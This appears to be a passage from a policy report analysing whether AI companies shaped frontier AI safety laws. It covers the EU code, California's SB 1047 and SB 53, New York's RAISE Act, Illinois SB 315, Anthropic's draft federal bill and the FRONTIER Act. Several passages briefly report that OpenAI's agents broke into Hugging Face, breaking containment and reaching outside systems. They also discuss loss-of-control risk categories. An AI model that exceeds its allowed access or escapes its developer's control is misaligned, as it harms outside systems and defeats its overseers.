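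Meta had the same special access as other providers, so its refusal to sign counts against the idea that the industry simply wrote the code. The Act still applies to Meta. A company that has not signed must show the AI Office in some other way that it meets its legal duties, and xAI must do so for transparency and copyright.

From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $7 billion could be fined up to $210 million, which is 210 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

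The code would also have given a regulator more grounds to question a change like Anthropic's. A company that signs must send the AI Office its full framework and later updates, and promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. The company still chooses the criteria for "acceptable", but the AI Office can question them under a statute that requires the company to reduce serious risks, whether or not its policy contains a pledge to pause.

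### What companies tell federal agencies

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in the written comments that American federal agencies often invite before making rules or issuing guidance. If companies were capturing officials through superior information, their comments might contain more technical evidence than anyone else's.

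The researchers collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They began with 13,698 comments and removed those shorter than two pages, mass mailings and other unsuitable files, which left 2,664. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, after checking their output against comments labelled by hand. They compared kinds of commenters, adjusting for length because longer comments cite more sources.

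Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. Comments from civil society groups, universities and government bodies contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and over three times as many legal sources. Universities cited roughly eight times as much research as businesses.

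The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other groups did, but found no reliable difference. About half the business comments contained a self-citation. Just 38 commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

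Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That is a fair reading of the citations, but citations may be the wrong evidence to use. A company's advantage lies partly in what it knows from training and selling its own models, and it may have no published source to cite for that. An official may find an uncited claim from OpenAI about its own tests more persuasive than ten university papers, and be less able to check it.

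The business category also covers every kind of company that commented, so it shows little about the few that train frontier models. The researchers did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Their study covers federal agencies, whereas SB 53 went through a state legislature and the European code through negotiations with companies.

### Existing practice or influence

If legislators adopted company frameworks because they worked, some evidence that the frameworks made companies safer should have existed by 2025, and it did. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But most of this evidence comes from the companies, and Anthropic now says that its danger levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected.

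Legislators also left out the part of the policy that Anthropic credits with changing its behaviour. The company built the filters because its policy required them before it could release more dangerous models. SB 53 requires a company to describe its danger levels and protections, but not to make release depend on them. California therefore seems to have adopted a method that was available, familiar and cheap to comply with, rather than a proven one.

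Company influence is part of the explanation. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53. Industry opposition to SB 1047 had also helped make a narrower bill the realistic option. But the experts Newsom consulted recommended transparency, and the basic idea of a scaling policy came from a non-profit. The evidence that companies limited how far California would go is stronger than the evidence that they dictated what it adopted.

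A company can also influence a rule without lobbying for it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the practices of leading AI companies to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. Anthropic openly hoped for this and counts the laws that followed as a success for its policy.

The European case weakens the claim that industry access alone explains weak rules. Model providers had special workshops with the people writing the European code, yet they ended up with stricter duties than California imposed. An important difference is that the EU had already passed a binding law before the workshops began. The companies could bargain over how to meet the law's requirements, but defeating the code would not have removed those requirements.

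## Who supported and who opposed the state laws

In the American states, unlike in Europe, a company that helped defeat a bill avoided all the duties the bill would have imposed. Lobbying in the states is therefore better evidence of what each company wanted.

We would expect large companies to resist attempts to weaken a demanding bill under entry-barrier capture, but to oppose the bill under corrosive capture and accept it once its strictest requirements are removed. Four bills can be used to test these predictions.

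| Bill | Strongest duty in an early text | Duty in the final text | Penalties before and after | Company positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Give "reasonable assurance" that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with a new state division setting standards | Take "reasonable care" and submit to outside audits | Large penalties even without harm, later mostly limited to actual or imminent harm | Anthropic: support if amended (23 July 2024), then cautiously favourable (21 August). OpenAI: opposed (21 August). Google and Meta: opposed (summer 2024) |
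| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Submit to outside audits | Publish and follow a framework the company writes | Late amendments cut the fines, to at most $1 million per violation | Anthropic: endorsed (8 September 2025). OpenAI: asked for other ways to comply (August 2025). Google and Meta: no endorsement |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Do not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish and follow a framework the company writes, and report incidents within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats; cut to $1 million, then $3 million | Anthropic: no official position (June 2025), supportive after the rewrite (December). OpenAI: supportive after the rewrite (December) |
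| Illinois' SB 315, signed July 2026 | Submit to outside audits | Submit to yearly outside audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats, in the final law | Anthropic and OpenAI: supported (May 2026) |

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's amendments

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*.

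On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill, but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. The most important change would limit when the state could act. Under Wiener's text, California could seek large penalties from a company with inadequate precautions even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic wanted the state to step in before a disaster only if a company failed to publish or follow a safety plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent danger. Each company would decide what its plan contained. If a catastrophe happened, a company with a poor plan could share the liability even if someone else had misused its model.

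Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have written standards, and a requirement that cloud providers check the identity of large customers. It wanted narrower whistleblower protections and 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The company argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions. It said that applying its own scaling policy to a first product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities", and that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might lock the industry into bad practices. That argument was reasonable in 2024. But however good its argument, a company gains a great deal when it persuades a legislature to scrap a proposed regulator and let the company write its own standard.

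Anthropic got roughly half of what it wanted. The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division, greatly narrowed enforcement before harm occurred, and tied a company's liability to the quality of its plan. Legislators kept the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. They also moved some of the division's powers to another agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

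The letters are evidence against Erickson's 2026 inference that Anthropic preferred audits to liability because audits weigh more heavily on small rivals. In 2024 the company proposed liability and worried that compulsory audits might not serve their purpose. It also asked for a way to raise the bill's threshold over time, and for an exemption for anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting another company's model. Both changes would have reduced the number of companies covered.

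OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier models raised national security questions, which belonged to the federal government, and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That was nearly true, since almost all of OpenAI's objections were to a state doing the regulating. But the federal measures it praised were voluntary commitments, an executive order, and bills to support a testing institute, research and education. None of these would have made a company answer to a court for inadequate precautions, as SB 1047 would have.

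Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Elon Musk was the main exception among the owners of AI companies. He said in late August that California should probably pass the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it applied strict standards to large models regardless of how people used them, and that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The second objection is nearly the opposite of the complaint that safety rules harm small developers.

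### SB 53 loses its audits

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill that was weakened further before it passed. The San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments removed third-party audits, cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and relaxed the reporting rules. Under the final text, a company has to report stolen model weights (a model's trained parameters) only if the theft leads to death or injury, which is too late for the report to serve as an early warning.

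Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. It announced its endorsement on 8 September, about a week after Wiener removed the audits from the bill. The timing does not prove that Anthropic asked for this. Wiener did not respond to a request for records of his contacts with the industry, and officials in the legislature declined to release them, so outsiders cannot tell who wanted which change.

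SB 53 lets companies decide what their frameworks contain, penalises them for dishonesty about those frameworks, gives them 15 days to report most incidents and creates no powerful new regulator. Anthropic had asked for all of this in its letter of July 2024, but the law omits the liability that was supposed to make companies write good plans. Amodei had warned Newsom in August 2024 that with transparency alone, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which has much the same weakness. Anthropic could fairly say that nothing stronger was likely to pass after the veto, though it had helped weaken the vetoed bill and had never fully endorsed it.

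OpenAI wanted less regulation than SB 53 would impose. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked the Trump administration in March 2025 to override state AI laws. In August, it urged California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to both, so neither would have been much of a burden for it.

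### The governor rewrites New York's bill

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, had written a stronger bill than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to sign it, veto it or bargain for changes.

Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with SB 53's wording, almost unchanged. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what the sponsors recovered in the final deal.

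| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent more than $100 million on training computation | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | As Hochul proposed |
| Unsafe models | No release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
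| What counts as an incident | Included evidence of increased risk, such as stolen weights | Mostly harm that had already happened | Mostly harm that had already happened, but a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred is enough |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors also won a new state office to oversee AI developers, and a requirement that companies describe their precautions in "detail". Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. He may have been right, but the comparison was with a Californian law that had also lost its audit requirement. The shorter deadline matters less than it appears to because it applies to fewer kinds of events. A company that discovers a theft of its model weights may not have to report it within 72 hours if nobody has been hurt yet.

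The direct evidence suggests that Hochul asked for the rewrite. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that her office insisted on California's approach: "We could not get them to see our point of view on that." *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, which criticised the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair complaint about a ban on "unreasonable" risk, but it does not explain a tenfold cut in the fines or why a company should not have to report stolen weights.

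Industry groups had tried to influence Hochul. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads in the weeks before her deadline. Leading the Future, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores more than six months before his congressional primary, so some people suspected the ads were aimed at Hochul. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the group had scared her. Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, also helped her raise money in San Francisco.

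Hochul's spokeswoman said donations had no effect on her decisions. The other side had raised money for her too, including nearly $250,000 at an event that Bores co-hosted. Lapowsky's sources also said her proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry lobby, wanted, and that Tech:NYC preferred some of the original wording. If so, Hochul was not just copying the lobby's requests. She may have wanted to avoid a fight with donors, or to match California while President Trump was threatening states that made their own rules. The lobbying probably mattered, but nobody has produced evidence that a particular company dictated the changes.

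Of 79 letters to legislators about the original bill, 73 supported it, including some from start-ups and venture capital firms. Anthropic took no official position when the stronger version passed in June. The company's Jack Clark said publicly that he worried it was too broad and might endanger smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support in December, after Hochul had secured the rewrite.

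The change in who the law covers is especially hard to reconcile with a plan to burden rivals. The original bill would have covered a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales, but the final law does not cover such a company until its revenue grows. Hochul's proposal also dropped a provision aimed at developers that use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, a method that DeepSeek reportedly used. American companies hoping to hinder a cheap Chinese competitor would have wanted to keep that provision.

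### Illinois and the liability shield

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic first backed opposing bills. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and its central provision was a shield against liability (PPC Land, 2026). A developer would not have been liable if its frontier model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, as long as the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly (Munis, 2026).

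Victims would therefore have had to prove much more than carelessness. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on stricter liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically does not affect its liability for highly dangerous activities.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 but later qualified its position. A spokesperson said in April that the company backed the bill's approach because it reduced serious risks while keeping the technology available. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later called its blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the shield. The second claim is hard to believe without knowing what else in the bill attracted OpenAI,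 because apart from the shield, SB 3444 mainly offered a duty to publish a safety plan, with no means of enforcing it.

Anthropic opposed the liability shield in SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", even though the shield would have protected Anthropic too. This position was consistent with its 2024 letters. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models seriously harmed a child.

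By May both companies supported SB 315, which resembles the laws in California and New York but adds yearly audits. Anthropic says it was the first AI company to back the bill. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House unanimously. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Anthropic sent representatives to the signing on 6 July.

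OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315, which included audits. Advocates had wanted audits in both earlier laws but failed to keep them in, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The two companies' support for SB 315 is the best evidence against the idea that companies endorse a rule only after legislators remove its strongest duty.

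The duty is still modest. Scott Wisor, whose organisation Secure AI helped shape the law, points out that auditors will check whether a company follows its framework, and a company could follow a bad framework perfectly. Late amendments also clarified that the bill created no civil liability. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, attributes the amendments to requests from Anthropic, Secure AI, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans, without saying who wanted which. The amendments also defined more clearly who could carry out an audit and what it had to cover, so Anthropic's involvement did not simply weaken the bill.

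Other parts of the industry remained opposed. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that the Illinois bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective" judgements without national standards. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, asked legislators to reject the bill. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network said the audits would force start-ups to spend their money on lawyers. The law would not apply to his members unless their annual revenue exceeded $500 million, a sum he described as "actually not that much money" for a fast-growing AI company.

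### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI proposed federal licences in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and sought relief from state laws in 2025. It then supported SB 315 as part of a new strategy that it called "reverse federalism". OpenAI said in July 2026 that if Congress did not override state laws, states could still create a national standard in practice by passing laws that mirrored one another.

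The company still wanted federal law to replace the state laws eventually. In June it had published a blueprint for Congress, which the Institute for Security and Technology describes as a proposal to write the three state laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. The company could therefore support SB 315 and still want a ceiling on regulation. In Schweikert's report, Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, asked whether modest laws would lead to stronger ones or become "the long-term norm".

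OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* lists testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports as the main elements. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December, and said OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted.

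Lehane also endorsed four Californian bills, and admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* says OpenAI had lobbied against some. Newsom signed two of the bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day the essay appeared. Both concern outside evaluation and audits. OpenAI's support came too late to help either bill through the legislature, and the company gave up little by accepting what was about to become law.

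Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which gave the company a good reason to change its mind about the danger. It also had a good reason to want to look responsible, because politicians were angry about the break-in and a public sale of shares was approaching. Either motive would have led to the same essay, so OpenAI's response when Congress considers a specific duty it dislikes will be better evidence of its motives.

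NDTV reported that critics close to the White House saw the proposal as a way to protect the leading companies and raise costs for smaller ones. But OpenAI asked for rules that would apply only to the few companies that build the most powerful models, and said the framework should not restrict open models. A company trying to shut out open-weight competitors would not normally propose that exemption.

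### Money for and against Alex Bores

The split in the industry became most visible in elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate their spending with candidates. By June 2026 Leading the Future had backed candidates in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

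Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own, mostly to support industry-friendly candidates in California.

The two camps spent money on opposite sides of the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, in which Bores was a candidate. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and that groups favouring AI safety, including Public First Action, spent $19 million to help him. By then, super PACs concerned with AI had spent a little over $50 million on all the year's elections, just over half of it on this primary. The headline's reference to OpenAI could mislead, because the company's best-known link to Leading the Future is its president,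 Brockman, and a donation from him is not a donation from OpenAI.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, by about four percentage points. Leading the Future should not get credit for the result, because Lasher had been the favourite and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him. Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores and told both companies that he would not take direction from them.

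Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress and is not a neutral observer, thinks the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to warn them that it would target anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First Action wanted to assure them of its help. If he is right, the campaign against Bores could discourage legislators from writing strong bills even though it did not put an opponent of regulation in Congress. This effect would be almost impossible to measure, because there is no record of the bills that politicians were too nervous to introduce.

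### Which kind of capture the lobbying fits

The entry-barrier argument predicts opposition from Andreessen Horowitz, because the firm invests in companies that hope to challenge the leaders. Opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta is much harder to reconcile with that argument. They could afford SB 1047's tests more easily than almost anyone, so if the bill had been a good way to keep out competitors, opposing it was against their own interest. Their opposition also cannot have been a pose to make the bill look tough, since the bill did not become law.

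The entry-barrier argument could still hold in a narrower form, in which only Anthropic was seeking an advantage. Anthropic already had a safety framework, so a law requiring one would have cost Anthropic less than it would have cost a developer starting from nothing. But because of the thresholds, the developers starting from nothing were mostly other very large companies. A rule that makes Meta or xAI do what Anthropic already does might help Anthropic compete with them, but it would not apply to start-ups.

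Corrosive capture explains more of the bargaining. Companies fought SB 1047, and lobbyists pressed for changes to SB 53 and RAISE. The strongest duties disappeared, and Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the weakened version of RAISE. The pattern is much clearer for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which offered qualified support for SB 1047 while the bill still contained audits and liability, and later paid to help elect the legislator who wrote the stronger RAISE bill. The pattern is also less clear in 2026 than in 2025, because both companies accepted the audits in Illinois in 2026.

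Showing capture requires identifying a duty that would have served the public and that legislators dropped under industry pressure. Industry opposition to a bill is not enough, since some bills are bad. A ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable" risk is a doubtful example, because a company could not easily know in advance what the ban covered. A duty to report stolen model weights is a better example, because it was clear, would have cost little and would have given officials a chance to act before anyone was hurt. Gounardes wrote it into RAISE specifically to close the gap California had left, but it was dropped in December.

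## Anthropic's draft federal bill and its critics

State legislators wrote the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and companies tried to change them, but Anthropic wrote its own federal bill. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had been quietly showing members of Congress the draft, which covers frontier AI safety. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

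Anthropic wrote the draft for a few congressional offices that might have copied it into law, so it is useful evidence of what the company wants. A company commits itself to much less when it publishes an essay calling for strict rules.

### How the draft would stop a dangerous model

Anthropic based the draft on a policy framework it had published in June. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarise Politico's account of how it would work:

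1. Frontier developers would write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce.
2. Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically examine each company and its models. The company could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.
3. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
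4. Commerce could not suspend the model itself. It would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to do so.
5. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model.
6. The federal law would override state laws on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) cites the June framework on which companies would be covered. The framework sets the cut-offs at $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending.

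The bill's instructions to the judge matter as much as its list of risks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes a requirement that the court decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. But thezvi notes that Commerce could get a temporary order before the company could respond, so the process would not always be slow.

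### A danger that is months away

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The company's filters block such requests today, but the evaluator expects someone to get around them within six months and thinks thousands could die. The danger is on the draft's list and could kill far more than 50 people, but it is not imminent.

The reported text would not require the evaluator to alert Commerce within 72 hours. Officials might still learn of the finding from the company's published reports and could urge the company to improve its filters, but they could not order it to, because the draft gives Commerce no power to decide what counts as a safe model. A judge could not suspend the model under the new law, no other federal agency could step in, and California could not impose its own audit.

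Commerce could prepare its case and go to court once someone was about to defeat the filters, if it found out in time. Victims could sue after a disaster, since the draft preserves state liability law. The company might well fix the problem voluntarily, but the draft leaves that decision to the company until the danger is close.

### Why safety advocates objected

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said in remarks quoted by thezvi that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought the bill would protect people from catastrophe less than existing law does, because it would weaken the states' powers while giving the federal government a power it could hardly ever use. He objected mainly to a clause that would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent a catastrophe. State courts can already order a defendant to stop doing something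 dangerous, whether or not a law mentions AI.

thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order stopping further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. If Calvin reads the clause correctly, states could no longer obtain such an order.

Calvin also objected that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. This omission matters less than it seems to, because a judge would consider the harm of an order only if there were already an imminent risk of catastrophe. The lack of deference is a bigger obstacle, because a judge with no technical training would have to reach an independent view of a new kind of danger, perhaps within hours, while the company's engineers argued against the order.

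thezvi concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone. The company had reason to be afraid. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. In June, federal export restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models from the 12th until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

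Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to be lenient, had a more mixed view of the draft. He called it "pretty reasonable" and said other leading developers had not done as much. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, mainly because the draft gave officials almost no power to write rules and made an emergency shutdown harder. He said even someone who takes safety seriously might limit those two powers, since a president who disliked a company could easily abuse them. Bullock preferred some of the draft's provisions to FRONTIER's, including those on auditors' access to information. Hashim also praised the draft's sections on company security and on models that break out of containment.

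Bullock's explanation is plausible for the shutdown power, which an official could use to punish a company quickly, but less convincing for the lack of licences for evaluators. A hostile administration could abuse a licensing system by approving only evaluators it controlled, but a law could guard against that with published criteria and a right of appeal. Anthropic's draft instead lets evaluators certify themselves, which also means the company does not have to satisfy a government-vetted evaluator.

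### Whether the draft reaches too many companies

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, made the opposite complaint in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting a cartel. The draft leaked a month later, so he was not responding to its text. His accusation would apply to the draft if it imposed duties on challengers that rival proposals would exempt.

For comparison, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report on it and to report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, must also have a safety framework and a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed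 evaluator.

Two hypothetical companies have each trained a model large enough to fall under both proposals. The first spends $400 million a year on AI and earns $20 million a year. Its three-year totals are $1.2 billion and $60 million, so FRONTIER would require a framework and an audit, while Anthropic's June framework would exempt it. The second spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and has no revenue. Anthropic's framework would cover it fully, but FRONTIER would require only model reports and incident reports.

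The case of the second company, a well-funded challenger with nothing to sell yet, therefore gives the entry-barrier argument some support. Anthropic's proposal is easier on the first company, which is smaller. Anthropic also proposed a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of FRONTIER's, but exceeding it would not by itself bring a small company under the proposal's rules.

### Cimino's reply

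Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. He said the draft put the June framework into legislative language at policymakers' request and left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law, such as Amodei's ideas about slowing development, which were too new. thezvi replied that a company circulating a bill is showing what it is asking for, so Congress will take a weak draft to mean that a weak law would be acceptable.

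Cimino said Anthropic had taken the harm threshold directly from California law. The numbers match those in SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to define the dangers a company must plan for and gives California no power to block a model. In Anthropic's draft, the same numbers determine when the government can intervene, so setting them too high does more harm. The draft's list of causes is also shorter than California's, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

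thezvi argued that the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, would not have triggered anything under these thresholds. This goes too far. Cimino said the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which is what happened in July. It also lets a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. The criticism holds for the blocking power, because the attack would not have met the test for a court order.

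Cimino defended the courts' role by comparing it to how judges handle urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He said the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, but that the standard of proof could not be so high that officials never used the power. He also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That appears to conflict with Politico's account, in which no other agency could suspend a model, unless the draft distinguishes export restrictions from suspensions. The practical difference between the two was small in June, because Anthropic halted access to both models.

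He promised several changes:

- The wording on pre-emption would make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.
- Anthropic would look at stricter requirements for reporting incidents.
- It would propose requirements for evaluators and look for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks whichever evaluator seems likely to approve its model.
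- In the coming months it would explore how the government could adjust the pace of development across the industry.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company admitted the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough". Imprecise drafting could explain a clause that reaches too far, but not why the bill would leave out licensing and rulemaking when the best-known rival bill already contained both.

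### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

FRONTIER has six sponsors, three from each party, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated the Senate version. The Senate text was not public in September, but Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) carries a Reuters account of its main ideas.

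| Clause | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | The company's own framework | The company's framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | Reasonable steps to prevent harm |
| Outside testing | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves | Commerce licenses evaluators for the largest companies; others in the "large" tier need a yearly audit | Commerce can send government auditors |
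| Harm needed for a block | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same numbers | Still under negotiation |
| Causes that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Those three, plus chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and violence, extortion or theft by a model acting alone | Still under negotiation |
| Who can block a model | A judge, if Commerce asks | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | The government, with a role for federal courts |
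| State laws | Overrides those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports; bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risks | Overrides those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Stops states from enforcing laws on certain risks |

FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft use the same numerical threshold for harm, so the threshold cannot make one weaker than the other. Mother Jones objected that Anthropic's list leaves out AI-powered fraud. FRONTIER would count fraud only if a model committed it without meaningful human oversight and caused more than $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

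FRONTIER also has its own version of the clause that stops other agencies from acting. Nobody in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. The difference is that the commerce secretary, the one official who could act, would not need a judge's permission. The secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The company could ask for a hearing inside the department, but no court could review the order in that time unless the company challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. A court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is a much easier test for the government to meet than review "without deference".

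Forty-five days is more than twice as long as Anthropic's models were unavailable in June, so a company that expects unfair treatment has an honest reason to prefer a judge. But waiting for a judge could harm the public if a model really is about to cause a disaster. FRONTIER at least requires the secretary to explain each order to Congress within three days.

Both proposals set a 72-hour deadline, but they count it from different points. FRONTIER counts from the evaluator's decision that a model poses an imminent danger. If an evaluator made that decision on the third day of a 30-day assessment, Commerce would know by the sixth day. If Anthropic's draft counts from the end of the assessment, as Politico described it, the evaluator could wait until day 33.

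FRONTIER would do more to address a virus threat that is six months away. At least every six months, a licensed evaluator would have to send its findings to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. If new information overturned an earlier finding that the company's protections were adequate, the evaluator would have to report this within seven days. The company would have 14 days to tell the evaluator how it planned to respond to a regular report. Officials could demand another assessment and fine a company up to $1 million a day for withholding information or failing to respond.

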